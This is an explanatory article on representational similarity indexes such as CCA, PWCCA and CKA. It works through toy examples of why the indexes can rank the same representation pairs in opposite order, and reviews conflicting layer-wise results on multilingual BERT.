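# Why two neural representations can look similar under one index and different under another

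## What is being compared when two representations are compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Together, a layer's activations form the network's internal description of the input at that depth, called a representation. Researchers compare representations to learn whether two separately trained networks form similar ones, or whether a multilingual model represents a sentence and its translation similarly. They typically use a similarity index, a formula that takes two representations of matched inputs and returns one score, where 1 usually means a perfect match.

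There are dozens of similarity indexes, and they can give opposite answers. In one multilingual model, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) showed the representations of different languages becoming less similar with depth, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) showed them becoming more similar over the first five layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the evidence on whether models become more alike as they get larger also depends on whether the index measures global or local similarity. Which features of the data make two correct formulas disagree, and how can a researcher tell an artefact of the formula from a real difference between the representations?

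### The activation matrix

In a hypothetical example, a network processes four short sentences, and one of its layers has only two neurons. Neuron 1 responds to the topic and neuron 2 to the tense.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centred | Neuron 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps. | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The cat slept. | 7 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| The bank lends. | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
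| The bank lent. | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The two columns of raw numbers form the activation matrix X, with n = 4 rows (one per input) and p = 2 columns (one per neuron). Real matrices are much larger. Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) used 768 neurons and 15,000 inputs per language in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*. A language model also produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) in a sentence, so researchers have to choose a pooling rule that reduces these vectors to a single row.

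Each row of X contains all neurons' responses to one input, and each column contains one neuron's responses to all inputs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron's representation as this second list of responses. X depends on both the network and the inputs, so a similarity score computed on one set of inputs could change on another.

The second representation, Y, may have a different number of columns, but it needs the same number of rows in the same order. Row 3 of Y has to come from the input that produced row 3 of X, or from its counterpart. The indexes measure whether inputs that differ in X also differ in Y, and that comparison is meaningless without this pairing. Swapping the middle two rows in a copy of the centred table above leaves the same four points but lowers linear CKA between the copy and the original from 1 to 0.22.

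The right-hand columns of the table show the values after centring, which subtracts each neuron's average from its column. A neuron that fires at around 100 for every input adds a large constant that doesn't help distinguish the inputs. Many indexes rely on dot products (multiply two rows entry by entry and add up), and such constants dominate them. In the raw table, "The cat sleeps" and "The bank lent" have a dot product of 10, which makes them look alike. After centring it is −10, as it should be for two sentences that differ in both topic and tense.

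Centring, however, assumes that two representations are equivalent if they differ only by a constant shift, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. If a multilingual model placed every French sentence at the same fixed offset from its English counterpart, the two languages could occupy separate regions of the space, but the similarity score would still be perfect after subtracting each language's own averages from its matrix.

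### Why neurons in two networks do not line up

The simplest method, comparing X and Y column by column, fails for two separately trained networks because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, and reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match, does not change what the network computes. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to resemble neuron 17 in another.

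Besides ordering its neurons differently, one network may spread over many neurons what another keeps in one. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy regression task from different random starting weights. The most active neurons of the two networks look unrelated when their activations are plotted over the dataset. But when the researchers looked for matching combinations of neurons, the leading pairs of curves were almost identical up to a sign. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes more generally that comparing coordinates directly across networks is usually not meaningful.

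In some cases, the columns of two matrices do correspond. Each column in a classifier's output layer has a fixed meaning, and Klabunde and colleagues warn against using indexes that disregard column order there, because such an index would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if one put all its probability on "cat" where the other put it all on "dog". Neurons also correspond when both matrices come from the same layer of one network, which matters a good deal for multilingual models.

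### Rotation, stretching and principal components

Because the columns of the two representations do not match, an index must give the same score after some changes to a representation. Researchers call this an invariance of the index, and most disagreements between indexes come from the choice of invariances.

Plotted with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical, the four centred sentences are the corners of a rectangle 6 units wide and 2 units tall. The cat sentences are on the right, the bank sentences are on the left, and the present-tense sentences are at the top.

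Rotating the rectangle by 45 degrees about its centre moves "The cat sleeps" from (3, 1) to about (1.4, 2.8), and both neurons now respond to a mixture of topic and tense. The distances between sentences stay the same, although anyone inspecting the neurons one at a time would think that the layer had changed completely. A rotation replaces X with XQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and the table of dot products between inputs stays the same because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Rotations belong to a wider family called orthogonal transformations, which also includes reflections and reorderings of neurons.

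An invertible linear change replaces X with XA, where A is any matrix that a second matrix can undo. It can stretch some directions and squeeze others. For example, shrinking the rectangle's width to a third and tripling its height moves "The cat sleeps" to (1, 3). No information is lost, because the reverse operation restores the original, but the nearest neighbour changes. Before the change, the nearest sentence to "The cat sleeps" was "The cat slept", 2 units away, while "The bank lends" was 6 units away. Afterwards, "The bank lends" is 2 units away and "The cat slept" is 6 units away.

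Raghu and colleagues argued that an index should treat the stretched rectangle as the same representation, because a linear layer placed directly afterwards could reverse the stretch without altering the network's behaviour. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, disagreed. Their main objection is that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent (the standard training procedure) learns the directions with the most variation first. They would count rotations as harmless and stretches as real differences. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) likewise treats rotations and reflections as harmless by default, because they preserve the distances between inputs. In some settings, though, even rotations matter. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings built so that each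 axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", which is lost when the embeddings are rotated.

Principal components make the disagreement easier to state. The variance along a direction in the plot is the average squared distance from the centre after each point is projected onto a line through the centre in that direction. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance available at right angles to those before it. For the original rectangle, the first component is topic, with variance 9, and the second is tense, with variance 1, so topic accounts for 90% of the variance. Rotating the rectangle rotates the components with it without changing their variances, whereas the stretch makes tense the first component and topic the second.

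Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these components, so the distances also agree fairly well across networks. An index that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones.

### Three uses of the same score

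The earliest comparisons in this literature are between two networks given the same inputs. The networks may differ in their starting weights, architecture or training data, or they may be one network at two stages of training. Recent work also compares models that cannot take the same input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) pairs each image with its caption, so that a row of X comes from a vision model and the matching row of Y from a language model.

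The same formulas can compare two layers of a single network. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA this way to show that a network was deeper than it needed to be. They repeated the layers of an image classifier eight times and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Consistent with this, when they trained a simple classifier on each layer, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

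Singh and colleagues describe both of these as the typical setting for canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the family to which PWCCA belongs. They add a comparison in which they fed one network the same sentences in several languages and compared its representations at the same layer. X might hold the representations of the English sentences and Y those of their German translations. Because the network is constant and the inputs vary, a low score does not indicate a difference in training. It may reflect how the model processes the two languages, a loose translation, or both.

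Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, object to carrying the indexes over in this way. Both languages run through the same neurons, so their representations can be compared neuron by neuron, but CCA and CKA don't use this correspondence. It matters because most of these studies try to explain why a model tuned for a task in English often works in French without further training. The final classifier attaches its weights to particular neurons, so French input has to produce suitable values in those neurons. A French representation that matched the English one only after a rotation would score perfectly on CKA but could still be useless to that classifier. This reasoning seems right to me, but it applies only to transfer. It may well make sense to discount rotations when studying whether the two languages share a geometry.

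Some studies change the network and the inputs together. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) compared separately trained single-language models on translated sentences. To help separate the two effects, they included a pair of English models, one of which received paraphrases made by translating the sentences into French and back.

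### What "convergent" and "divergent" mean

Authors use words such as "convergent" for several different findings. Sometimes "convergent" means only that one pair of representations has a high score. That score is a level of similarity, so "similar" describes the finding better.

Two languages converge with depth when the score between them rises from each layer to the next within one network, and diverge when it falls. Singh and colleagues used "diverge" in this sense. *First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) reported the opposite pattern with CKA, in which languages converge up to layer 5 and then diverge. The trend is separate from the level of the score, so two languages whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 diverge with depth even though they are similar throughout.

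Convergence with model size is a trend across networks in which pairs of larger or more capable models have higher similarity scores than pairs of smaller ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, predicts this kind of convergence but implies nothing about convergence with depth. Raghu and colleagues use "convergence" to describe change over training time, reporting that layers near the input settle into their final state before most of the later ones.

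Specifying a trend toward convergence still leaves open what is converging, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calls the notion underspecified for this reason. A rising score shows growing agreement in what that index measures, but other aspects of the same representations may be moving apart.

### How a trend can reverse with no error in either score

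The four sentences are enough to produce a reversal. Suppose the English representation is the original rectangle at both a shallow and a deep layer, and only the French representation differs between the two layers. All values are already centred.

| Sentence | English, both layers | French, shallow | French, deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps. | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| The cat slept. | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
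| The bank lends. | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |
| The bank lent. | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 1) |

At the shallow layer, the French representation is the stretched rectangle. It encodes topic and tense, as the English one does, but tense is strong and topic is weak, the reverse of English. At the deep layer, French has the same strong topic direction as English, but its weak second neuron follows a pattern unrelated to tense.

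CCA finds the pairs of directions that correlate most strongly, regardless of their variance. At the shallow layer both pairs have a correlation of 1, so the average is 1. At the deep layer one pair still has a correlation of 1 but the other has a correlation of 0, so the average falls to 0.5. PWCCA gives the topic direction three times the weight of the other, so it falls only from 1 to 0.75. Linear CKA weights each pair by the variance along its directions in both representations. Its value is 18/82, or 0.22, at the shallow layer and 81/82, or 0.99, at the deep one.

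The languages diverge with depth under CCA and PWCCA but converge under CKA. Both trends reflect real changes in the table. The French representation loses the tense distinction, which lowers the CCA scores. The distances between its sentences also become nearly the same as in English, which raises CKA.

Shi and colleagues generalize this point by treating each index, together with a threshold and a procedure for applying it, as a test that a pair of models passes or fails. One test is stronger than another if every pair that passes the first also passes the second. Sometimes neither test is stronger, so a pair can pass either one and fail the other.

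A reversal therefore shows that a choice changes the conclusion, but not that the conclusion is wrong. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) separates these two claims because the first requires only varying the choice, while the second requires knowing the right conclusion. The right answer is visible in the toy table, where someone chose the numbers, but usually not in a trained network with 768 neurons per layer.

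## How the indexes are computed and why they can rank the same pairs in opposite order

In the four-sentence table, the scores moved in opposite directions because CCA gave the weak second neuron as much weight as the strong first one, whereas CKA gave it almost none. Those weights follow from the formulas, where X has n rows and p₁ columns, Y has n rows and p₂ columns, p₁ ≤ p₂, and the columns of both are centred.

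### Canonical correlation analysis

Multiplying the columns of X by a set of weights w and adding them up gives a list of n numbers, Xw, with one number per input. In the four-sentence example, the weights (1, 0) give the topic list (3, 3, −3, −3), and (1, 1) gives a mixture of topic and tense. CCA, a method that the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, proceeds in rounds:

1. Find the weights for X and the weights for Y whose two lists correlate most strongly. Their correlation is ρ₁, the first canonical correlation.
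2. Repeat the search among lists that have zero correlation with the earlier lists from the same matrix. This gives ρ₂, which cannot exceed ρ₁.
3. Stop after p₁ rounds, when X has no directions left.

Software reaches the same numbers without searching. It first whitens each matrix, which means recombining the columns until they all have length 1 and no correlation with one another: Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise Q_Y. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its own principal axes.) Two summaries are common:

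mean CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ

mean squared CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ ρᵢ²

Stretching X affects neither of them. If X is replaced by XA, where A is an invertible matrix, every list Xw can still be produced as (XA)(A⁻¹w), so each round finds the same best correlation. The drawback is that a direction's variance doesn't affect its weight. In a layer of 768 neurons, each direction's correlation has a weight of 1/768 in the mean, whether the direction accounts for half of the variance or a millionth.

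### SVCCA and PWCCA

Weighting all directions equally is a problem if most of them are noise, and there is some evidence that trained networks don't need most of their directions. Raghu and colleagues took a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier and restricted its output to the 25 directions that agreed best with a second network. The classifier was nearly as accurate as with all 512.

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. They then picked out the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst between an early checkpoint and the halfway point. The best 100 stayed stable for the rest of training, while the worst 100 soon became uncorrelated with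 their earlier values. They concluded that the unstable directions are probably noise and that the plain mean of the correlations therefore understates similarity.

SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes the weak directions before applying CCA. It finds the principal components of each matrix, keeps just enough of the largest ones to explain 99% of the variance, and averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced matrices. The threshold is ambiguous because the paper's main text refers to variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. Squaring increases the large components' share of the total, so a threshold on variance usually keeps fewer components than the same threshold on singular values.

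Raghu and colleagues motivate the first step with three sets of directions. A has 50 dimensions. B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B but carry useful information in C. CCA gives the same 50 perfect correlations for A with B as for A with C, even though A captures everything that matters in B and only part of what matters in C. Discarding the weak components would reduce B to about 50 dimensions and leave C at 200, but the average correlation wouldn't change, because its denominator is the size of the smaller set, which is 50 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to look at the number of components kept, which the final score doesn't include.

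PWCCA keeps every direction and changes the average. Let hᵢ be the list that CCA found in X in round i, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the j-th column of X, meaning the activations of neuron j. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. A canonical direction gets a large weight αᵢ if it accounts for much of what the neurons of X do. Morcos and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 200 dimensions and 2,000 data points. Some of the dimensions held a signal common to both matrices and the rest held independent noise. As the share of signal dimensions shrank, the plain mean dropped steeply, SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA hardly changed.

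Morcos and colleagues made the noise in that test weaker than the signal. They justify this by pointing to network compression, where engineers can often delete small weights without much harm. This makes it plausible that weak directions are mostly noise. But the test can only show that PWCCA works well when weak directions are mostly noise, and a weak direction could also hold a real distinction, as tense did in the four-sentence example.

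### Linear CKA

CKA starts from the inputs instead of the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues brought it into the comparison of neural networks in 2019 from research on kernel methods, and they note that its linear version is the same formula as the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since 1976. It takes three steps:

1. For each representation, compute the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
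2. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The sum is large if pairs of inputs that are alike in X are also alike in Y.
3. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, where the size ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

This index is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

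We can also compute the sum in step 2 from the neurons, because ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖². The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, so CKA doesn't require matching individual neurons. Computing it this way also takes much less computation and memory when there are many inputs. With 15,000 sentences and 768 neurons, each table in step 1 has 225 million entries, whereas YᵀX has about 590,000.

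Dot products are one choice of kernel, the function that measures how alike two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and a small σ emphasises close neighbours. The two kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and they used the linear one by default.

### Procrustes distance, RSA and mKNN

Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection Q: d = min ‖XQ − Y‖. In closed form, d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*, where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre both matrices and scale them to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, so d² ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so strong directions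 have more weight in CKA than in Procrustes distance. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that, with suitable normalization, Procrustes distance gives upper and lower bounds on the average difference between the information decoders recover from the two representations.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. A researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in X, does the same in Y, and correlates the two tables of distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes such a table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasizes. Because RSA compares only the tables, one can come from a brain and the other from a model. The researcher chooses both the distance and the correlation. Kriegeskorte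 and colleagues compared inputs by Pearson correlation and then compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) points out that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with Euclidean distances and an extra centring step.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) used to compare vision and language models, compares only which inputs lie closest together in each representation. For each input i, let N_X(i) be its k nearest neighbours in X and N_Y(i) its k nearest neighbours in Y. The score is the average of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k over all inputs. If input i has ten neighbours in each representation and five are in both sets, it contributes 0.5. A related index, k-NN Jaccard similarity, divides by the number of distinct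 neighbours in the two sets, so the same input would contribute 5/15, or 0.33. As You and colleagues stress, the score doesn't take into account how far away the neighbours are. It does depend on k, and must rise to 1 as k approaches the number of available inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the original study used k = 10.

In the four-sentence table, squared Procrustes distance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 between the shallow and the deep layer, and mKNN with k = 1 rises from 0 to 1, so both, like CKA, indicate that the languages converge. RSA with Euclidean distances rises from −0.38 to 0.99 with Pearson correlation but stays at 0.5 with Spearman correlation. At the deep layer, the distances 6 and 6.3 are swapped in French relative to English. This swap barely lowers the Pearson correlation, but it lowers the Spearman correlation as much as the swap of 2 and 6 does at the shallow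 layer.

### One sum with two sets of weights

CCA starts from neurons and CKA from inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues showed that they compute nearly the same sum. Projecting all n inputs onto the i-th principal component of X gives a list of n numbers. The squared length of this list, λᵢ, is n times the variance of the component, and uᵢ is the list scaled to length 1. For Y, the corresponding quantities are μⱼ and vⱼ. Because uᵢ and vⱼ each have mean zero and length 1, their dot product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is their correlation, and the overlap is the square of that correlation.

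In this notation, the table of dot products between inputs splits into one piece per component:

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ vⱼvⱼᵀ

The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. The entry-by-entry product of uᵢuᵢᵀ and vⱼvⱼᵀ adds up to ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩². Putting the two expansions into the formula for CKA therefore gives

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

CCA whitens both matrices first, and whitening sets every λᵢ and μⱼ to 1. The numerator loses its weights, and what remains is

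mean squared CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

Both formulas compare every principal direction of X with every principal direction of Y. Mean squared CCA counts all overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each overlap by the eigenvalues of its two directions. For representations of equal width, mean squared CCA is the linear CKA of the whitened matrices. If, in both representations, the standard deviation along one direction is ten times that along another, its variance is 100 times as large, and CKA gives the overlap between the two larger directions 10,000 times the weight of the overlap between the two smaller ones.

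Other indexes fall between the two. If the weights come from X alone, the sum becomes Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / Σᵢ λᵢ, which is the share of variance in X that a linear regression on Y can explain. Kornblith and colleagues prove that PWCCA equals this quantity if one squares both the canonical correlations and the dot products inside αᵢ.

Canonical ridge allows a gradual shift between CCA and CKA. It adds a penalty κ to CCA, which changes the weight of each overlap to λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) times μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ). With κ = 0, every weight is 1, as in CCA. As κ grows, the weights become nearly proportional to λᵢμⱼ, and with suitable normalization the score approaches CKA. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using canonical ridge for exploration because researchers would have to choose κ, which makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

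### A worked reversal

Suppose X has 21 neurons. The first neuron's activations are 10u₁, and the others' are u₂ through u₂₁, where the u's are uncorrelated vectors with mean zero and length 1. X then has strength 10 on u₁ and strength 1 on each of the other twenty directions. This gives it one eigenvalue of 100 and twenty of 1, so the first component holds 100/120, or 83%, of the variance.

In pair A, the second representation is Y, which shares only the strong direction, u₁, with the first. Y also has strength 10 on u₁, but its other twenty neurons have strength 1 on new directions v₁ to v₂₀, which are uncorrelated with all the u's.

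- Mean CCA: one canonical correlation is 1 and twenty are 0, so the mean is 1/21 = 0.05.
- PWCCA: u₁ has weight 10 and each of u₂ to u₂₁ has weight 1, so the score is 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33.
- CKA: only one overlap is not zero, and it has weight 100 × 100. Each table has size √(100² + 20), so the score is 10,000/10,020 = 0.998.
- Squared Procrustes distance: XᵀY has a single singular value of 100. After scaling to unit norm the distance is 2 − 2 × 100/120 = 0.33.

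Pair B compares X with W, which has the same 21 directions but has strength 10 on u₂ and strength 1 on all the others, including u₁. W contains everything that X contains, but its strongest direction is different.

- Mean CCA and PWCCA: every canonical correlation is 1, so both scores are 1 whatever the weights.
- CKA: the overlap on u₁ has weight 100 × 1, the one on u₂ has weight 1 × 100, and nineteen others have weight 1. The score is 219/10,020 = 0.02.
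- Squared Procrustes distance: the singular values are 10, 10 and nineteen 1s, which add up to 39. The distance is 2 − 2 × 39/120 = 1.35.

| Index | Pair A: same strong direction, different weak ones | Pair B: same directions, different strengths | More similar pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.05 | 1 | B |
| PWCCA | 0.33 | 1 | B |
| SVCCA, all components kept | 0.05 | 1 | B |
| SVCCA, one component kept | 1 | 0 | A |
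| Linear CKA | 0.998 | 0.02 | A |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.33 | 1.35 | A |

Both rankings are valid. If the 20 weak directions are noise, pair A is more similar because it shares everything else. If each weak direction encodes something the network uses, such as tense, number or negation, the other pair is more similar, because Y has lost 20 of the 21 distinctions in X and W has lost none.

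SVCCA can produce either ranking, depending on how many components its threshold keeps. A threshold of 80% of the variance keeps only the first component, which holds 83%. SVCCA then compares u₁ with u₁ in pair A and u₁ with u₂ in pair B, so the scores are 1 and 0 and the pairs rank in the same order as under CKA. If the 80% is applied to the sum of singular values instead, as Raghu and colleagues do in their appendix, SVCCA keeps fifteen components and the score of pair A falls to 0.07. SVCCA with all 21 components is ordinary CCA, and at the usual threshold of 99% of the variance it keeps twenty and ranks the pairs as CCA does.

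When the ridge penalty κ is below about 4.7, pair B is more similar, and above that value pair A is. Both pairs score 0.60 at the crossing point. Klabunde and colleagues describe a shape metric with partial whitening, controlled by a parameter α. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains that α = 0 whitens the data completely and α = 1 leaves the data unchanged. In this example the order also changes with α, at a value of almost exactly 0.5. The ranking a researcher reports therefore depends on the chosen value of κ or α.

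The PWCCA score of 0.33 assumes that CCA returns u₂ through u₂₁ for the twenty canonical correlations that tie at 0 in pair A. Because of the tie, any other set of twenty uncorrelated lists that span the same space is equally valid. If the software returns lists that each mix all twenty neurons evenly, their weights add up to about 89 instead of 20, and PWCCA falls to 0.10. Noise in real activations breaks exact ties, but small canonical correlations of nearly equal size probably still make the weights somewhat unstable for the same reason.

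### Which changes leave each score alone

The table below assumes centred columns, unit norm for Procrustes distance, and Euclidean distances for RSA and mKNN.

| Index | Reordering neurons | Rotation | Multiplying everything by one constant | Any invertible linear change | Same score if X and Y trade places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the kept components span the same space | yes |
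| PWCCA | yes | in Y only | yes | in Y only | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RSA | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| mKNN | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The transformations that leave an index unchanged can depend on its settings. If the researcher does not scale X and Y to unit norm, doubling X changes its Procrustes distance to Y. If mKNN uses cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance, adding the same vector to every point in X can change the score unless the researcher centres the data first.

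Unlike the other indexes, PWCCA combines two quantities with different invariances. The canonical correlations ρᵢ stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either matrix. The weights αᵢ are computed from the neurons of X, so transforming X can change them. Stretching Y therefore has no effect on PWCCA, but stretching X can change it unless the correlations are all equal.

This also makes PWCCA asymmetric. Take a two-neuron X with activations 10u₁ and u₂, and a two-neuron Z with activations u₁ and 10v, where v is unrelated to both u's. They share u₁, which is the strong direction in X and the weak one in Z. With X first, PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91. With Z first, it is 1/11, or 0.09. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their measure isn't a true distance for this reason, and Kornblith and colleagues combined the scores from the two orders before using it. A PWCCA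 score comparing English with French is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states which language came first.

Rotating X also changes the weights, because αᵢ sums the absolute values of dot products over neurons. In pair A, rotating only the first two neurons of X by 45 degrees makes their activations (10u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (10u₁ − u₂)/√2. The weight of u₁ rises from 10 to 14.1, that of u₂ rises from 1 to 1.4, and PWCCA goes from 0.33 to 0.41, even though the distances between inputs stay the same. Squaring the dot products would remove this effect, because rotation doesn't change the sum of their squares.

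But reordering the neurons only changes the order in which the PWCCA formula adds the same numbers. The overview table in Klabunde and colleagues' survey marks PWCCA as sensitive to reordering, which doesn't fit the formula the survey gives.

### Should an index ignore scale?

Raghu and colleagues argue that a following linear layer can undo a stretch. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where X is the representation, W is the layer's weight matrix, β is a constant and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix A stretches X to XA, replacing W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, because XA · A⁻¹W = XW. An index that distinguished X from XA would therefore be measuring an arbitrary detail.

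Morcos and colleagues trained five image classifiers on correct labels and five on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. PWCCA showed that in later layers the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the memorizing networks did. Cosine and Euclidean distances between the raw activations missed this difference. However, those distances compare neuron 17 in one network with neuron 17 in another, so they would also miss the similarity between representations that differ only by a rotation. The experiment shows that an index needs some invariance, but it doesn't favour CCA over an index that is invariant to rotation and sensitive to stretching.

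*Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling a feature, or storing it in more neurons, changes its weight in linear CKA, which also counts against relying on scale. In pair B, the strength of 10 on u₂ could come from one very active neuron or from a hundred identical neurons of strength 1. Copying a neuron adds no information, but enough copies can lower CKA from near 1 to near 0.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that gradient descent learns strong directions first, so if training stops early, the weak directions may never have much influence on the result. By this argument, even the hundred copies of one feature matter, because the next layer will learn from that feature faster. By contrast, rotating a layer's activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged if the starting weights are random and favour no direction, as is usual.

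Both sides can cite batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each neuron's activations. Raghu and colleagues found nearly perfect SVCCA similarity between batch normalization layers and the layers just before them, as expected from an index that ignores scale. Kornblith and colleagues take the popularity of batch normalization as evidence that scale matters, since engineers use it to improve training.

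Their second argument is that distances between inputs, which also depend on scale, are useful in practice. Methods that transfer the style of one image to another, for example, rely on distances between activations. Scale can also carry structure that is consistent across networks. Kornblith and colleagues studied translation models that alternate between attention sublayers, which move information between words, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word separately. Before each sublayer, these models multiply each neuron's activation by a learned factor. After this step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern in which sublayers of the same type resembled one another. CCA could not show this pattern because it gives identical scores before and after the multiplication. This is fairly good evidence that scale isn't always arbitrary, but it doesn't establish how much weight scale should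 have.

An index that is unaffected by rotations and by the rescaling of single neurons is also unaffected by every other invertible linear transformation. Any invertible matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection), so if no step changes the index, their product doesn't either. An index with this invariance, such as CCA, cannot distinguish representations once neurons outnumber inputs.

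The linear-layer argument is about what a network could compute from a representation if the next layer adapted to it, while the arguments from training and distances are about how prominent each distinction is. A researcher who wants to know whether tense is linearly available in both networks has reason to use CCA, despite its sensitivity to noise. CKA or Procrustes distance suits a researcher who wants to know whether the networks arrange their inputs alike.

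The linear-layer argument no longer applies when X and Y represent two languages in one network, the case that Del and Fishel raised. The same weight matrix W multiplies both representations, so the network cannot use a separate A⁻¹W to undo a stretch of only one of them.

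## One multilingual model, two opposite trends with depth

In 2018, Google released multilingual BERT, a 12-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles in just over a hundred languages. The training data had no labels showing which sentences were translations of each other. Even so, after further training on a task in English (fine-tuning), the model can often do the same task in French or Russian. This may be because it represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way. Two groups of researchers measured this similarity layer by layer and reported opposite trends.

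### Falling similarity: PWCCA on CLS vectors

Singh and colleagues took their inputs from XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used 14 of XNLI's 15 languages, leaving out Thai because the model had no training in it. They then added 14 more languages, including Danish and Kazakh, by running the first 15,000 examples through Google Translate.

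BERT places a special token, CLS, at the start of every input. During pretraining, the model used this token's last-layer vector to predict whether the second sentence in the input followed the first in the source text. Researchers therefore often treat the CLS vector as a summary of the whole input. Singh and colleagues used it this way at every layer and compared the vectors across languages with PWCCA.

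The scores were highest in the layers nearest the input, fell steadily with depth, then jumped at the last layer. Next-sentence prediction is a poor match for XNLI, where the second sentence often wouldn't follow the first in ordinary text. They therefore also fine-tuned the model on XNLI and measured again, but the scores still fell with depth. They concluded that BERT is "not an interlingua", that is, not a common space in which sentences with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. In their view, the deeper layers refine the features that separate languages, and they speculated that these features are mostly grammatical.

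They attribute the jump at the last layer to a classification layer with only three classes. But the jump also appears in the pretrained model, which had not yet learned the three XNLI classes. Next-sentence prediction, which has two possible answers, may have had a similar effect.

### Rising similarity: CKA and behavioural tests

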